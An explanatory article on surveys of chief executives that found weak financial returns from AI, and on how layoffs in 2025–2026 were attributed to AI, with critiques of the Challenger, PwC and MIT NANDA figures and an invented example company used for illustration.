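# CEO surveys on weak AI returns and the layoffs blamed on AI in 2026

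## How job cuts and returns are attributed to AI

During 2025 and 2026 a growing number of large employers named artificial intelligence (AI) as a reason for cutting staff. The Irish Times (2026) reported in August 2026 that Salesforce, Lufthansa, Accenture and Standard Chartered had all attributed job cuts at least partly to AI. By then a widely quoted American tally had linked more than 180,000 job losses to AI since May 2023, including 112,000 in 2026. Yet surveys of executives kept finding that most companies had seen little financial return from AI. In January 2026 the accounting and consulting firm PwC reported that most chief executives were struggling to turn AI investment into tangible returns (*CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low*, 2026).

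If AI saves most companies no money, it's hard to see how it could be doing the work of the people they dismiss. Some commentators concluded that it wasn't, and accused employers of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for job cuts they made for other reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, suspected some companies of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". Some writers also use the term for cuts that employers make too early in the hope of savings from AI. A more neutral term is "AI-attributed job cut", which means a cut for which the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI caused it.

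### Saved hours, productivity and financial return

People who say that AI "works" or "doesn't work" in business may have different measurements in mind. A task-level time saving is the time a worker gains on a particular piece of work, such as drafting a letter. Labour productivity is output per worker, which a large survey of executives published in February 2026 measured as the volume of sales per employee. A financial return is higher revenue or lower costs that a company credits to AI. A tool can save workers plenty of time without raising labour productivity or producing a financial return.

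Harbour Claims is an invented company that processes claims for insurers. It has 100 employees, sells $20 million of services a year and spends $18 million, including $80,000 on each employee. It buys an AI tool that summarises files and drafts letters for its 40 claims handlers. Each handler saves four hours of a 40-hour week, for a total of 160 hours, the working time of four full-time people. The tool costs $120,000 a year, the same as an older software licence that the company cancels.

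Nothing else in the accounts changes. Sales stay the same because the insurers send the same number of claims at the same price, and the wage bill stays the same because nobody leaves. The handlers spend their four hours checking the tool's drafts, ringing claimants back sooner and working through a backlog. Harbour's chief executive could truthfully tell one pollster that AI has made the staff faster and another that it has brought no return.

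| Harbour Claims, per year | Before the tool | With the tool | With the tool and four fewer jobs | With the tool, fewer clients and four fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $20.0m | $20.0m | $20.0m | $19.2m |
| Total costs | $18.0m | $18.0m | $17.68m | $17.68m |
| Profit | $2.0m | $2.0m | $2.32m | $1.52m |
| Employees | 100 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Sales per employee | $200,000 | $200,000 | about $208,000 | $200,000 |

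Real companies show something similar. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 80% of respondents reported that AI had improved their individual productivity. This figure reflects respondents' judgement of their own work and doesn't measure whether their employers sold more or spent less. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *GenAI Success Metrics* describes a large American public college where generative AI became part of daily administrative work while staffing and working hours held steady. The researchers studied the content of the work and the quality of decisions but didn't time the tasks, so the college is comparable only in its stable headcount.

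Suppose Harbour then cuts four jobs and the remaining 96 people handle every claim. Costs fall by $320,000, and sales per employee rise by about 4%. The return appears only now because, in this example, saved hours become money only when people are dismissed. A survey taken a month earlier would have found no return from AI, but that would not have been evidence that the company needed all its staff. Cutting the jobs is harder than it looks, because the tool freed a tenth of the week for each of 40 people rather than the whole week for four, so Harbour would have to redistribute the work. If it paid each departing employee a year's wages, it would also lose the first year's saving.

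In a less flattering version, Harbour loses some clients, its sales fall to $19.2 million, and it dismisses four people because there is less work. It still owns the tool, so it mentions AI in the announcement. Profit has dropped and sales per employee are unchanged, but anyone who reads only the announcement sees the same four job cuts attributed to AI.

### Replacement, anticipation and paying for AI

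Employers who name AI may be making any of several claims, and the evidence that would support one can be irrelevant to another.

The replacement claim, that AI already does the work of the people the company is dismissing, is the boldest. To support it, an employer would need to show that the tool was running before the cut and that the same volume of work still gets done to about the same standard. It would also need to rule out that other people have picked up the work, whether contractors, a cheaper office abroad or colleagues working late. At Harbour, the useful records would be claims closed per handler, error rates and spending on outside help. Sales per employee is a cruder check, since a price rise or a new contract can change it, but it would at least distinguish a company that kept its clients from one that lost them. If the claim is true, the accounts should show lower costs fairly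 soon after severance is paid.

An anticipatory cut is one an employer makes because it expects AI to do the work later. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that many announcements describe cuts of this kind below the headline. The employers write that they "expect that AI will cover this work", but in Cappelli's view "they're just hoping" and say this because they think investors want to hear it. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance*, drew the same conclusion from a survey of executives.

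In *You Cannot Replace the Wisdom You Have Already Fired*, Custers cites that survey as finding that 60% of 1,006 executives had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, while 2% tied large layoffs to AI already in place. Because the 60% includes reductions of any size and the 2% includes only large ones, comparing them makes cuts due to working AI look rarer than they are. It still seems likely that cutting jobs in anticipation of AI was common.

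No one can verify an anticipatory cut on the day it is announced. An outsider can ask whether the employer is running a trial, which tasks it covers and when the tool is due to take over, then check a year later whether the company rehired. A lack of returns at the time of the cut proves little, since the employer never said the savings had arrived, but it does bear on whether the forecast of savings was sensible.

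An employer may also cut jobs to pay for AI chips, software or engineers, in which case the AI needn't do any of the departed workers' tasks. Harbour could dismiss four people, spend the $320,000 saved on a new AI system and finish the year with the same total costs, a smaller staff and no work automated. Evidence for this kind of cut comes from budgets, which can show whether AI spending rose by about as much as wages fell and whether managers made the two decisions together. CFO Dive (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, the chief revenue officer of the firm that keeps the American tally, as saying, "Companies are shifting budgets toward AI investments at the expense of jobs." He saw "the actual replacing of roles" mainly in technology companies, where AI can take over coding.

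A single announcement can mix all of these. An employer might replace some support staff with AI now, lay off some analysts because it expects AI to do their work later, and spend the savings on computing, then describe all of this in one sentence about AI.

### How the Challenger count works

Most figures for AI-attributed job cuts in the United States come from one source, the monthly report of Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers hire this outplacement firm to help dismissed workers find new jobs.

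Challenger, Gray & Christmas bases its count of job cuts on announcements. According to the exchange operator CME Group (2025), the firm uses mass-layoff data from state labour departments. It adds up the jobs in each plan and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. The *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) lists 153,074 job cuts for that month, from nearly 450 separate plans. Depending on the announcement, the state recorded may be where the jobs are or just where the company has its headquarters. Some of the "cuts" are offers of early retirement.

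Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts each job cut under one reason only. Its reports don't say this, but the rows in its table of reasons for 2025 add up exactly to the year's total, which they couldn't do if a job appeared twice. When an employer mentions weak demand, too many managers and AI together, someone at the firm therefore has to choose one reason, and sometimes the firm uses its own judgement. When Amazon announced 16,000 cuts in January 2026, Andy Challenger noted in that month's *Challenger Report* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive had said AI would lead to job losses, but Challenger attributed the cut mostly to over-hiring and surplus layers of management. The month's total for AI was smaller than Amazon's cut alone, so most of those jobs must have been counted under another reason.

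No one tests whether the reasons employers give for job cuts are true, so the figures are "employer-stated reasons, not independently verified causes" (Search Engine Journal, 2026). Challenger, Gray & Christmas does not always distinguish between the two. In its report for December 2025, the firm wrote that employers had cited AI for that month's cuts, and in the next sentence that AI had "been responsible for" the year's. Andy Challenger was more cautious a month later: "It's difficult to say how big an impact AI is having on layoffs specifically." He added that the market seemed to be rewarding companies that mentioned AI, which gives them a motive to do so.

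The count also covers only announced job cuts. CME Group warns that the count combines layoffs planned for next month with those planned for a distant date, and that it doesn't separate dismissals from jobs that disappear as people leave. It also isn't seasonally adjusted. Cory Stahle, an economist at the job site Indeed, said in a report that HR Dive covered that public announcements "don't always translate into immediate changes in the layoff rate".

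For 2025, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) gives these totals:

| Stated reason | Announced job cuts, 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE actions | 293,753 | 24.4% |
| Market or economic conditions | 253,206 | 21.0% |
| Closing of a store, unit or department | 191,480 | 15.9% |
| Restructuring | 133,611 | 11.1% |
| Cost-cutting | 81,392 | 6.7% |
| **Artificial intelligence** | **54,836** | **4.5%** |
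| Bankruptcy | 38,883 | 3.2% |
| Acquisition or merger | 25,622 | 2.1% |
| No reason provided | 21,918 | 1.8% |
| DOGE downstream impact | 20,976 | 1.7% |
| Technological update (possibly AI) | 20,219 | 1.7% |
| Contract loss | 16,797 | 1.4% |
| Sixteen other reasons | 53,681 | 4.4% |
| Total | 1,206,374 | |

DOGE is the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's programme of cuts to the federal government. Its "downstream impact" is the loss of federal money to charities and private employers. Excluding the direct DOGE cuts, which were unrelated to business conditions, raises the share of job cuts attributed to AI from 4.5% to 6%. Also including the row for technological updates that were "possibly AI" raises it to about 8%. On any of these definitions, AI was a minor stated reason in 2025, well behind the economy and closures.

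It was growing rapidly, though. Employers had cited AI for 71,825 job cuts since the firm began tracking the reason in 2023, and about three-quarters of those came in 2025. The monthly counts varied widely. October had 31,039, more than half the year's total, and December had 142. Before October, the "possibly AI" row was larger than the AI row. A few big announcements, or a few decisions about which row to use, could have changed the year's figure considerably.

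The true number of jobs that AI eliminated could be higher or lower than 54,836. Employers who name AI because investors like it inflate the count. The count misses cuts by employers that don't disclose their use of AI, as well as reductions made by leaving vacancies unfilled. CME Group notes that it also leaves out jobs cut in small batches over a long period. AI can also eliminate jobs at a company that has never bought it, such as when a client automates its customer service and cancels an outsourcing contract, and the supplier then lays people off and reports a lost contract as the reason. The count doesn't show how large any of these errors is.

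### What executives believed about returns at the end of 2025

Teneo, a firm that advises chief executives, ran the better documented of the two surveys that people were quoting at the start of 2026. Between 14 October and 10 November 2025, it questioned more than 350 chief executives of public companies worldwide with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. It asked what percentage of their AI projects had delivered "a tangible ROI", or return on investment. In Teneo's *Scaling AI for Success*, the answers were 44% for internal uses, 40% for administrative ones and 39% for customer-facing ones.

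The headline figure from Teneo's survey, "fewer than half of projects", measures how many projects succeeded, not how much companies made overall. A company with four successes out of ten projects could have made a lot of money if one success was large, or lost money if the six failures were expensive. Teneo's own summary of the survey credited the largest companies with "solid returns" on their current programmes. An earlier IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, conducted in the first quarter of 2025, found that only 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return, Fortune reported. IBM applied a tougher test, since a project can make money and still fall short of what its sponsors promised, so the two figures don't show an improvement over the year.

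In Teneo's autumn survey, 68% of chief executives planned to spend more on AI in 2026. Among those at companies with revenue of $10 billion or more, 84% expected new AI projects to take longer than six months to pay off, while 53% of the 400 institutional investors Teneo also surveyed wanted a positive return within six months. That gap lends some support to the suspicion that executives felt pressure to show investors quick results. Most of the chief executives also expected AI to increase their hiring at all levels in 2026.

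In August 2025, MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) opened with a much more famous figure. It claimed that companies had put $30–40 billion into generative AI and that "95% of organizations are getting zero return". NANDA, a project with roots in the MIT Media Lab, develops protocols for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to Ramel (2025), the paper drew on a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, 52 structured interviews and 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences, all between January and June 2025. Fortune (2025) described the sample differently, as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

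The 95% figure is misleading, judging by where it seems to come from. NANDA found that 60% of organisations had evaluated custom or specialised AI tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into production. The remaining 95% therefore includes the 40% that had never evaluated such a tool, as well as those that had evaluated one and decided against it. On these figures, one in four organisations that ran a pilot got a tool into production, which is disappointing but much higher than one in twenty. The headline figure also leaves out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which nearly 40% of organisations reported deploying. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, fairly criticised NANDA for never making clear which group each percentage referred to.

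"Zero return" is also wrong because NANDA counted a specialised tool as a success only if users or executives credited it with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool with a modest benefit would fail. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor whom Raynovich quotes, pointed out that a project could be unsuccessful under this definition and still have returned something. He called for NANDA to release its full data or retract the report. NANDA described the figures as "directionally accurate" and warned that they came from interviews rather than company accounts, and that organisations may have defined success differently.

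NANDA concluded that most AI tools fail because they don't learn from use, and it recommended agent systems built on frameworks that included its own. Fortune (2025) noted that this could have given NANDA an incentive to skew the results but found no sign that it had. The MIT name gave the 95% figure an authority that 52 interviews could not. *How “95%” escaped into the world*, an essay from the newsletter Exponential View, traced the report to two academic authors in a single research group at the Media Lab. In a passage that beSpacific reprinted, the essay called the figure "not reliable".

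NANDA's interviews are more useful than its headline, especially on jobs. NANDA found that companies that did well with AI saved $2–10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts, and wrote that the gains came "without material workforce reduction". The tools sped up work without changing teams or budgets, much as at Harbour Claims. There were layoffs, mostly in customer support and administrative processing, but executives were reluctant to discuss their extent.

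Few people who repeated the 95% figure mentioned any of this. Before the end of 2025, the Office of Rep. Foushee (2025) in the US Congress cited it alongside October's surge in job cuts and questioned AI's effectiveness. By then the claim had changed again, and the office wrote that 95% of the pilots had "never moved beyond the testing phase".

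## January 2026: PwC asks 4,454 chief executives about returns

On 19 January 2026, at the start of the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, PwC (2026) published its 29th Global CEO Survey, in which 56% of chief executives reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI. This figure is more trustworthy than MIT NANDA's 95% because PwC questioned 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories and disclosed the wording of its questions, the dates of the survey and the make-up of the sample.

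PwC's research arm ran the survey from 30 September to 10 November 2025, almost the same weeks as Teneo's. The question about AI covered the previous 12 months, so the answers describe companies' use of AI from roughly autumn 2024 to autumn 2025. They don't cover 2026, when employers announced most of the job cuts attributed to AI.

PwC weighted the global figures by each country's gross domestic product (GDP). If a country produces a quarter of the surveyed countries' output but supplies only a tenth of the respondents, each of its answers counts two and a half times. This prevents numerous replies from small economies from dominating the result. The weighting doesn't adjust for company size, so within one country the head of a small family firm counts as much as the head of a multinational. The figures for single industries and countries are unweighted, so comparisons with the global figures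 are slightly inexact.

### Revenue and costs

Over those 12 months, 30% of chief executives had seen higher revenue from AI and 26% had seen lower costs. Both figures include the 12% who reported both benefits, so 44% had at least one (30 + 26 − 12) and 56% had neither. AI had raised costs, according to 22% of chief executives.

The Japanese edition of the report, PwC's *「AI時代」、不確実性を乗り越える*, includes a chart that combines the two answers:

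| Effect of AI, previous 12 months | Revenue fell | Revenue unchanged | Revenue rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs fell | 1% | 13% | 12% |
| Costs unchanged | 0% | 42% | 8% |
| Costs rose | 1% | 12% | 9% |

The cells add up to 98%, probably because of rounding and because PwC sometimes leaves out answers such as "don't know". The 56% includes the 42% of chief executives who said AI had changed neither revenue nor costs. Another 13% were worse off, nearly all of them because AI had raised their costs without bringing in more revenue. Hardly anyone mentioned that about as many companies had only lost money on AI as had gained on both measures.

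The 44% may overstate how many companies benefited on net, because it includes the 9% whose revenue and costs both rose, and PwC didn't ask which rose more. A company that spent $5 million on AI and sold $1 million more because of it would count as having a benefit.

PwC's press release added a confusing figure: "33% report gains in either cost or revenue". This could mean companies with exactly one benefit, which total 32% (18% with only higher revenue and 14% with only lower costs). Rounding could explain the one-point difference. ITPro's *CEOs are fed up with poor returns on investment from AI* read the figure this way, reporting that a third had gains "in one or the other". The figure can't include every company with at least one benefit, because those total 44%.

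The 33% fits the chart better as the share of companies that gained on at least one measure and got worse on neither (12 + 13 + 8 = 33%). On this reading, it includes the 12% with both benefits and excludes companies with mixed results, such as higher revenue and higher costs. *CEO confidence holds as AI gains shift* (2026), PwC's follow-up survey of 351 of the same chief executives, supports this. In it, PwC wrote that "about one-third" had reported "revenue gains, cost reductions, or both" in late 2025. But PwC didn't define the 33% in the press release, so this remains a reconstruction.

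Accounts of the result differ even within PwC. In March 2026 Paul Griggs, who leads the American firm, told chief executives in *AI reality check* that 43% of respondents saw higher revenue or lower costs and that "just as many (42%)" were "stuck" (Griggs, 2026). Both numbers match the chart to within rounding. But Griggs described the stuck companies as unable to get either benefit, and that description fits 56% of the sample. The 42% leaves out the companies that AI had made worse off, which makes the groups with and without a benefit look about equal when a clear majority had none.

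### What counts as no change

The survey's middle answer, "little to no change", included small changes as well as none. In PwC's *29th CEO Survey*, which gives the British results, 74% of chief executives reported little to no change in revenue due to AI, and 60% reported the same for costs. A company with a small saving could therefore be in the middle group. Respondents decided for themselves whether a small gain counted as an increase, and some decided it did. Of the British respondents, 21% reported an increase in revenue, and PwC noted that many of these increases were small.

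Harbour Claims clearly belongs among the 42% while it has its new tool and still employs all its staff. After it cuts four jobs and the remaining staff handle every claim, its costs fall by $320,000. This raises its profit by 16% but is less than 2% of its total costs, so its chief executive could reasonably answer "little to no change", even though AI had taken over the work of four people. Savings are harder to miss when a company dismisses a larger share of its staff, so that answer is easier to justify for a company that cuts 4% of its jobs than for one that cuts 30%.

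The answers are also estimates by people who may not know how AI affected their companies. A chief executive has to work out what revenue would have been without AI, and PwC didn't check the answers against company accounts. When PwC went back to the 351 chief executives in May and June 2026, roughly eight months later, about half changed their answer between positive impact, no change and negative impact. Real progress or new bills could explain some of the changes, but with so many, it seems likely that many chief executives could easily have answered differently the first time.

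### The companies in the sample

Most of the companies were much smaller than the ones whose layoffs made the news:

| Annual revenue | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Up to $100 million | 30% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 35% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 22% |
| $10 billion to $25 billion | 4% |
| $25 billion or more | 2% |

PwC doesn't account for the remaining 7%. On these figures, about 270 of the 4,454 chief executives (6%) ran companies with revenue of $10 billion or more. Salesforce, Lufthansa, Accenture and Standard Chartered would belong in that group, and Amazon, with revenue in the hundreds of billions, would be at the top of it. Harbour Claims, with sales of $20 million, would be in the lowest band. At Harbour's revenue of $200,000 per employee, a company with $100 million in revenue would employ 500 people. The 16,000 job cuts Amazon announced in January 2026 equal the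 entire staff of 32 companies of that size.

So the 56% describes a typical company fairly well, but it's weak evidence about any particular large one. Large companies might see returns sooner because they can spread the fixed cost of an AI system over more work, or later because they have more old software and more departments to coordinate. PwC's report doesn't break down AI returns by company size, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger. Teneo's sample, with its minimum of $1 billion in revenue, is closer to the employers in question, but Teneo asked about projects rather than the company as a whole.

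The companies in the PwC survey also differ in ownership, as 60% are private. Andy Challenger and Peter Cappelli both suspected that employers mention AI because investors reward it. A private company may have demanding owners, but it has no publicly traded shares whose price could rise after an announcement.

### How far companies had got with AI

PwC also asked how extensively companies were applying AI in different parts of the business. The shares answering "to a large or very large extent" were small everywhere:

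| Area of the business | Applying AI to a large or very large extent |
|---|---|
| Demand generation, such as marketing and sales | 22% |
| Support services | 20% |
| Products, services and experiences | 19% |
| Direction setting | 15% |
| Demand fulfilment | 13% |

These figures make the 56% much less surprising. PwC's chart doesn't limit the question on returns to companies with a serious AI programme, so a company that had barely started would normally have answered that AI had changed nothing, and many had barely started. In Britain, 8% of chief executives said they were deploying AI agents, 36% were in the early stages and 26% were planning to but hadn't begun. In PwC's separate 2025 survey of workers, only 14% used generative AI daily. Much of the 56% probably reflects how little companies were using AI, rather than how well it works where they use it heavily.

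Still, a company that had scarcely deployed AI would have no basis for claiming that AI had replaced its workers, though it might be cutting jobs in anticipation. The published survey doesn't identify the companies, so readers can't tell which ones had announced layoffs. PwC's report also gives no figure for jobs cut because of AI. A survey of nearly 6,000 executives, published the following month, did cover employment.

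Results varied by industry. In technology, media and telecoms, 38% of chief executives reported higher revenue from AI, compared with 30% globally. Private equity firms and other principal investors reported the least impact, with 82% seeing none on revenue and 64% none on costs, compared with about 67% and 50% globally (added up from the chart). Andy Challenger thought AI was actually replacing roles in technology, and the higher share reporting revenue gains there is consistent with that view. The support is weak, though, because extra revenue doesn't show that AI has replaced anyone, and most chief executives in this group didn't report higher revenue from AI.

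### The 12% with both benefits

PwC emphasized the one company in eight that had both higher revenue and lower costs, calling this group the "vanguard". Of these companies, 44% had applied AI extensively to their products, services and experiences, against 17% of the rest. PwC adjusted the comparison for industry, company size, country and other factors, so the gap isn't just due to the vanguard having more software companies.

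PwC's percentages can be used to estimate how often companies that apply AI extensively to their products get both benefits. Out of 1,000 companies, 120 would be in the vanguard, and 44% of those, or about 53, apply AI extensively to their products. Of the other 880, 17%, or about 150, do the same. So about 26% of the 203 extensive users have both benefits, compared with about 8% of the other 797 companies. The calculation is rough because it treats PwC's adjusted percentages as simple counts. Even so, extensive use seems to go with about three times the chance of getting both benefits, though around three-quarters of extensive users still don't get both.

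Whether extensive use causes the benefits is much less certain. PwC said the 12% achieved them by "putting strong foundations in place and applying AI more extensively across the business". The foundations include a clear plan for AI, formal risk processes and computer systems that AI tools can connect to. PwC added in its press release that companies with strong foundations were three times more likely to report meaningful financial returns. It also cited a separate analysis in which companies that applied AI widely to products, services and customer experiences had profit margins nearly four percentage points higher.

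For some analyses, PwC used a regression model designed to estimate what would happen to a company if one thing about it changed and everything else stayed the same. This only works if PwC has adjusted for everything that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed result, a big assumption that PwC states in its notes on method. For example, two insurers of the same size in the same country might keep different records, one with tidy digital files and the other with 30 years of paper. The first would find it easier both to put AI into its products and to save money with it. If the model doesn't include the state of their records, PwC will attribute the whole difference in savings to AI, and the second insurer will save less than expected if it copies the first.

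Causation could also run the other way, because a company that makes money from a small AI project has a good reason to extend AI to its products. It would then report both returns and extensive use. And since one person answered all the questions for each company, a chief executive who is enthusiastic about AI may exaggerate both. Foundations such as clean data and sensible planning probably help, but a single survey can't show how much of the difference they explain.

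PwC has a commercial interest in the survey's results, because it sells AI services and advertises them at the foot of the web page that carries the report. Mohamed Kande, PwC's global chairman, told Fortune (2026) that companies had forgotten "the basics", such as clean data, solid business processes and governance, and that the problem was execution, not the technology. PwC advises companies on execution, so its commercial interest is a reason to be careful with this explanation. It gives little reason to doubt the 56% figure, which reflects badly on AI.

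### The previous year's answers

A year earlier, PwC (2025) had asked 4,701 chief executives similar questions, mostly in October 2024, and 32% said generative AI had increased revenue over the past year. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the later 30%, since the earlier question covered only generative AI and the later one covered AI in general. The broader question should pick up more gains, so 30% after another year of investment is slightly disappointing.

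PwC's presentation changed far more than its numbers between 2025 and 2026. In January 2025 it wrote that many chief executives were seeing "promising results", although it acknowledged further down that almost two-thirds of companies had yet to see concrete financial results. In January 2026 about the same share reported higher revenue, but PwC led with the companies that weren't getting a return.

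The earlier survey also included questions that would have been useful in 2026. In it, 56% of chief executives said employees were using their time more efficiently because of generative AI, while 34% said it had increased profitability. (This 56% is unrelated to the later one.) At least 22% of companies must therefore have saved time without seeing higher profits, which is Harbour's situation before it cuts any jobs.

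In PwC's earlier survey, 13% of chief executives said they had reduced headcount in the previous 12 months because of generative AI, and 17% said they had increased it. PwC concluded that its data didn't point to a widespread loss of job opportunities. More than twice as many chief executives reported higher profits from generative AI as reported job cuts from it. Most of the companies that cut jobs may therefore also have reported higher profits, but PwC didn't publish the overlap. The 2026 report covers costs instead of profitability and has no equivalent figures on time or headcount, so it doesn't show whether that 13% share grew.

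### How "neither" became "zero"

PwC's wording was fairly careful. The press release referred to "no significant financial benefit", and PwC's *CEO Survey workforce insights* (2026), published in March, referred to "limited financial returns to date". Some reporters kept the qualification, including those at AB magazine, which wrote that business leaders were "yet to gain significant benefits".

Headlines tended to drop the survey's qualifications. In ITPro's headline, 56% of CEOs said that AI had "delivered zero cost or revenue improvements", though the article correctly reported no significant benefit. Tangermann's article, *Majority of CEOs Alarmed as AI Delivers No Financial Returns*, mentioned the 30% with higher revenue, but its headline presented a result about some companies as a result about AI in general. Fortune reported that 56% were getting "nothing out of it" and compared this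 with the MIT figure of 95%.

"Zero return" understates the results of companies whose small gains fell under "little to no change", and overstates those of the 13% for whom AI had only made things worse. PwC also didn't ask chief executives to compare the gain with the amount spent, which is what a return strictly means. Nor did it ask about benefits to customers that don't show up in the accounts, such as Harbour's quicker calls to claimants.

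Other mistakes were plain misreadings. Fortune also reported that only 10% to 12% of companies saw benefits "on the revenue or cost side", but that is roughly the share that saw both, while 44% saw at least one. Search Engine Journal's *56% Of CEOs Report No Revenue Gains From AI* erred the other way in its headline, because about 70% had reported no revenue gains. The 56% had reported neither revenue gains nor cost savings.

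The difference between "little" and "zero" matters most when people use the survey to judge layoffs, as commentators began to do in February 2026. If AI had achieved nothing at most companies, it couldn't have replaced anyone there, but if it saved them a little, it could have replaced a small number of workers.

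## January to March 2026: the reasons employers gave for cutting staff

Of the large employers whose job cuts made the news in early 2026, only Block, a payments company, came close to claiming that AI was already doing the work of the staff who were dismissed. Others said they were moving money to AI, or blamed excess management without mentioning AI. The weak returns in PwC's survey are mainly relevant to claims like Block's, because an employer can cut jobs to pay for AI long before AI produces any return.

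These are the main announcements, with three from late 2025 that people were still discussing in 2026:

| Employer | Date | Jobs | Reason given | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | September 2025 | 4,000 | AI, at least in part | Replacement |
| Amazon | 28 October 2025 | 14,000 | Too many layers; a need to move faster because of AI | Reorganisation |
| HP | November 2025 | Up to 6,000, over several years | An opportunity to "embed AI" | Anticipatory |
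| Autodesk | January 2026 | About 1,000 | Redirecting investment towards AI | Cut to fund AI |
| Pinterest | January 2026 | About 15% of staff | Partly, moving resources to "AI-focused roles" | Cut to fund AI |
| Amazon | 28 January 2026 | 16,000 | Too many layers, bureaucracy | AI not named |
| ASML | Late January 2026 | 1,700 | Too many layers | AI not named |
| Block | February 2026 | 4,000 | A smaller team with AI tools can do more | Replacement, partly anticipatory |
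| Atlassian | March 2026 | 1,600 | To "self-fund" AI investment | Cut to fund AI |

### Amazon and ASML

In June 2025 Amazon published a memo to staff from its chief executive, Andy Jassy. Most of it promoted the company's AI products, but near the end Jassy wrote that Amazon would need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in others. Jassy said it was "hard to know exactly where this nets out over time" but expected efficiency gains from AI to shrink the corporate workforce "in the next few years". Jassy announced no job cuts and did not say how many jobs would go. Jassy also wrote that Amazon was still near the beginning with AI and had more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications finished or in progress.

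On 28 October 2025 Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs, or about 4% of its 350,000 corporate employees, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Reveals the Real Reason Behind the Company’s 14,000 Job Cuts*. In a memo that Amazon posted, Beth Galetti, who runs human resources, said the company wanted less bureaucracy, fewer layers of management and more money for its "biggest bets". She mentioned AI only to explain why a company that was doing well would cut staff. AI was helping companies innovate faster, she wrote, so Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly" to keep up. That argument could be right even if AI did none of the work of the 14,000 people.

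Gizmodo reported that Amazon's quarterly sales rose 13% from the year before, to $180.2 billion. Asked about headcount on the earnings call two days after Amazon announced the cut, Jassy said it was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", as quoted in Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He attributed it to "culture", saying years of fast growth had left Amazon with too many people and layers.

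Some reporters treated this as a retreat from the June memo. It's a smaller retreat than it looks, because Jassy had predicted cuts over several years and "not right now" is consistent with that. But anyone who had read only the June memo would naturally have taken October's cut as the start of the predicted decline, and Galetti's passage on AI did little to discourage that interpretation.

Amazon (2026) announced another 16,000 job cuts on 28 January, in a memo that didn't mention AI. Galetti presented them as the rest of the same reorganisation, saying that some teams had finished their plans in October and others had needed until January. The two rounds total 30,000 jobs, or nearly 9% of the corporate workforce.

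A week later, Amazon (2026) reported that its profit for 2025 had risen to $77.7 billion, from $59.2 billion in 2024. Its free cash flow, which is the cash left after it pays for buildings and equipment, had gone the other way. It fell from $38.2 billion to $11.2 billion, mainly because of investment in AI. Amazon also said it expected to make about $200 billion in capital investments in 2026, compared with roughly $130 billion in 2025. (Some reports said "above $200 billion", but the company's own word was "about".)

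Most analysts believed Amazon was cutting jobs to free money for this spending, according to the Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer 'AI-Washing'?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. If each of the 30,000 jobs cost roughly $200,000 a year in pay and benefits, Amazon would save about $6 billion a year. That is only 3% of $200 billion, so the cuts couldn't have paid for much of the building programme, but it is more than half of Amazon's 2025 free cash flow, which would matter to a finance department. Amazon also ended the year with about $90 billion in cash, so it could have kept both the employees and the data centres for some time.

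Some evidence supports Jassy's explanation too. In the October memo, Galetti traced the effort to remove layers of management to a note that Jassy wrote in 2024, well before the forecast about AI. Axios pointed out that Amazon had grown from about 650,000 employees at the start of 2019 to around 1.6 million. Most of them did blue-collar work, however, so the growth is weak evidence that the offices had too many managers.

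Excess management and the cost of AI probably both played a part, since a company that wants cash has more reason to get rid of managers it thinks it can do without. Neither explanation involves AI doing the work of the people who left, and Amazon never claimed that it did. Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* still includes Amazon, based on the June memo, which was only a prediction.

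ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines for printing circuits on chips, announced 1,700 job cuts in late January, which it said it was making "at a moment of strength". Its reason was almost the same as Amazon's. Roger Dassen, the chief financial officer, said the company wanted to remove inefficient layers so that engineers "can be engineers again". ASML had even less cause than Amazon to use AI as an excuse, because demand for AI chips had been very good for its business. Zillman (2026) reported in *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* that its sales rose 16% in 2025 and its gross profit 19%.

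A technology company with rising profits can dismiss thousands of people without having found a machine to do their work. ASML is an example, if management's account is true. Chris Martin, a researcher at the job site Glassdoor, told Zillman that layoffs at healthy companies may be "a little bit of a hangover effect" from the competition for staff a few years earlier. An employer with that problem could cut jobs in 2026 whether or not it had bought any AI.

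### Moving money towards AI

Autodesk, which makes design software for architects and engineers, announced about 1,000 job cuts in January, mostly in sales. The Irish Times reported that the company was redirecting investment towards AI. In March, Atlassian, which makes project management software, said that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI".

Neither reason depends on whether AI can do the jobs being cut, and the same is true of any cut to fund AI. Autodesk might sell less with fewer salespeople, or it might have had too many to begin with.

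Pinterest, the image-sharing site, planned to cut about 15% of its staff, partly because it was "reallocating resources to AI-focused roles", the Oman Observer reported. The word "roles" suggests that some of the savings would pay for other employees. If Pinterest dismissed 15 of every 100 employees and then hired five AI specialists, its staff would shrink by 10%, but a tally of announced cuts would still show 15%.

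In a related case, Meta cut 1,000 jobs in January from its metaverse division, which works on virtual worlds, while it moved funding to AI devices, according to The Irish Times. AI is a product Meta hopes to sell here, and the dismissed employees' work stops rather than passing to AI. Companies have long closed one product line to pay for another.

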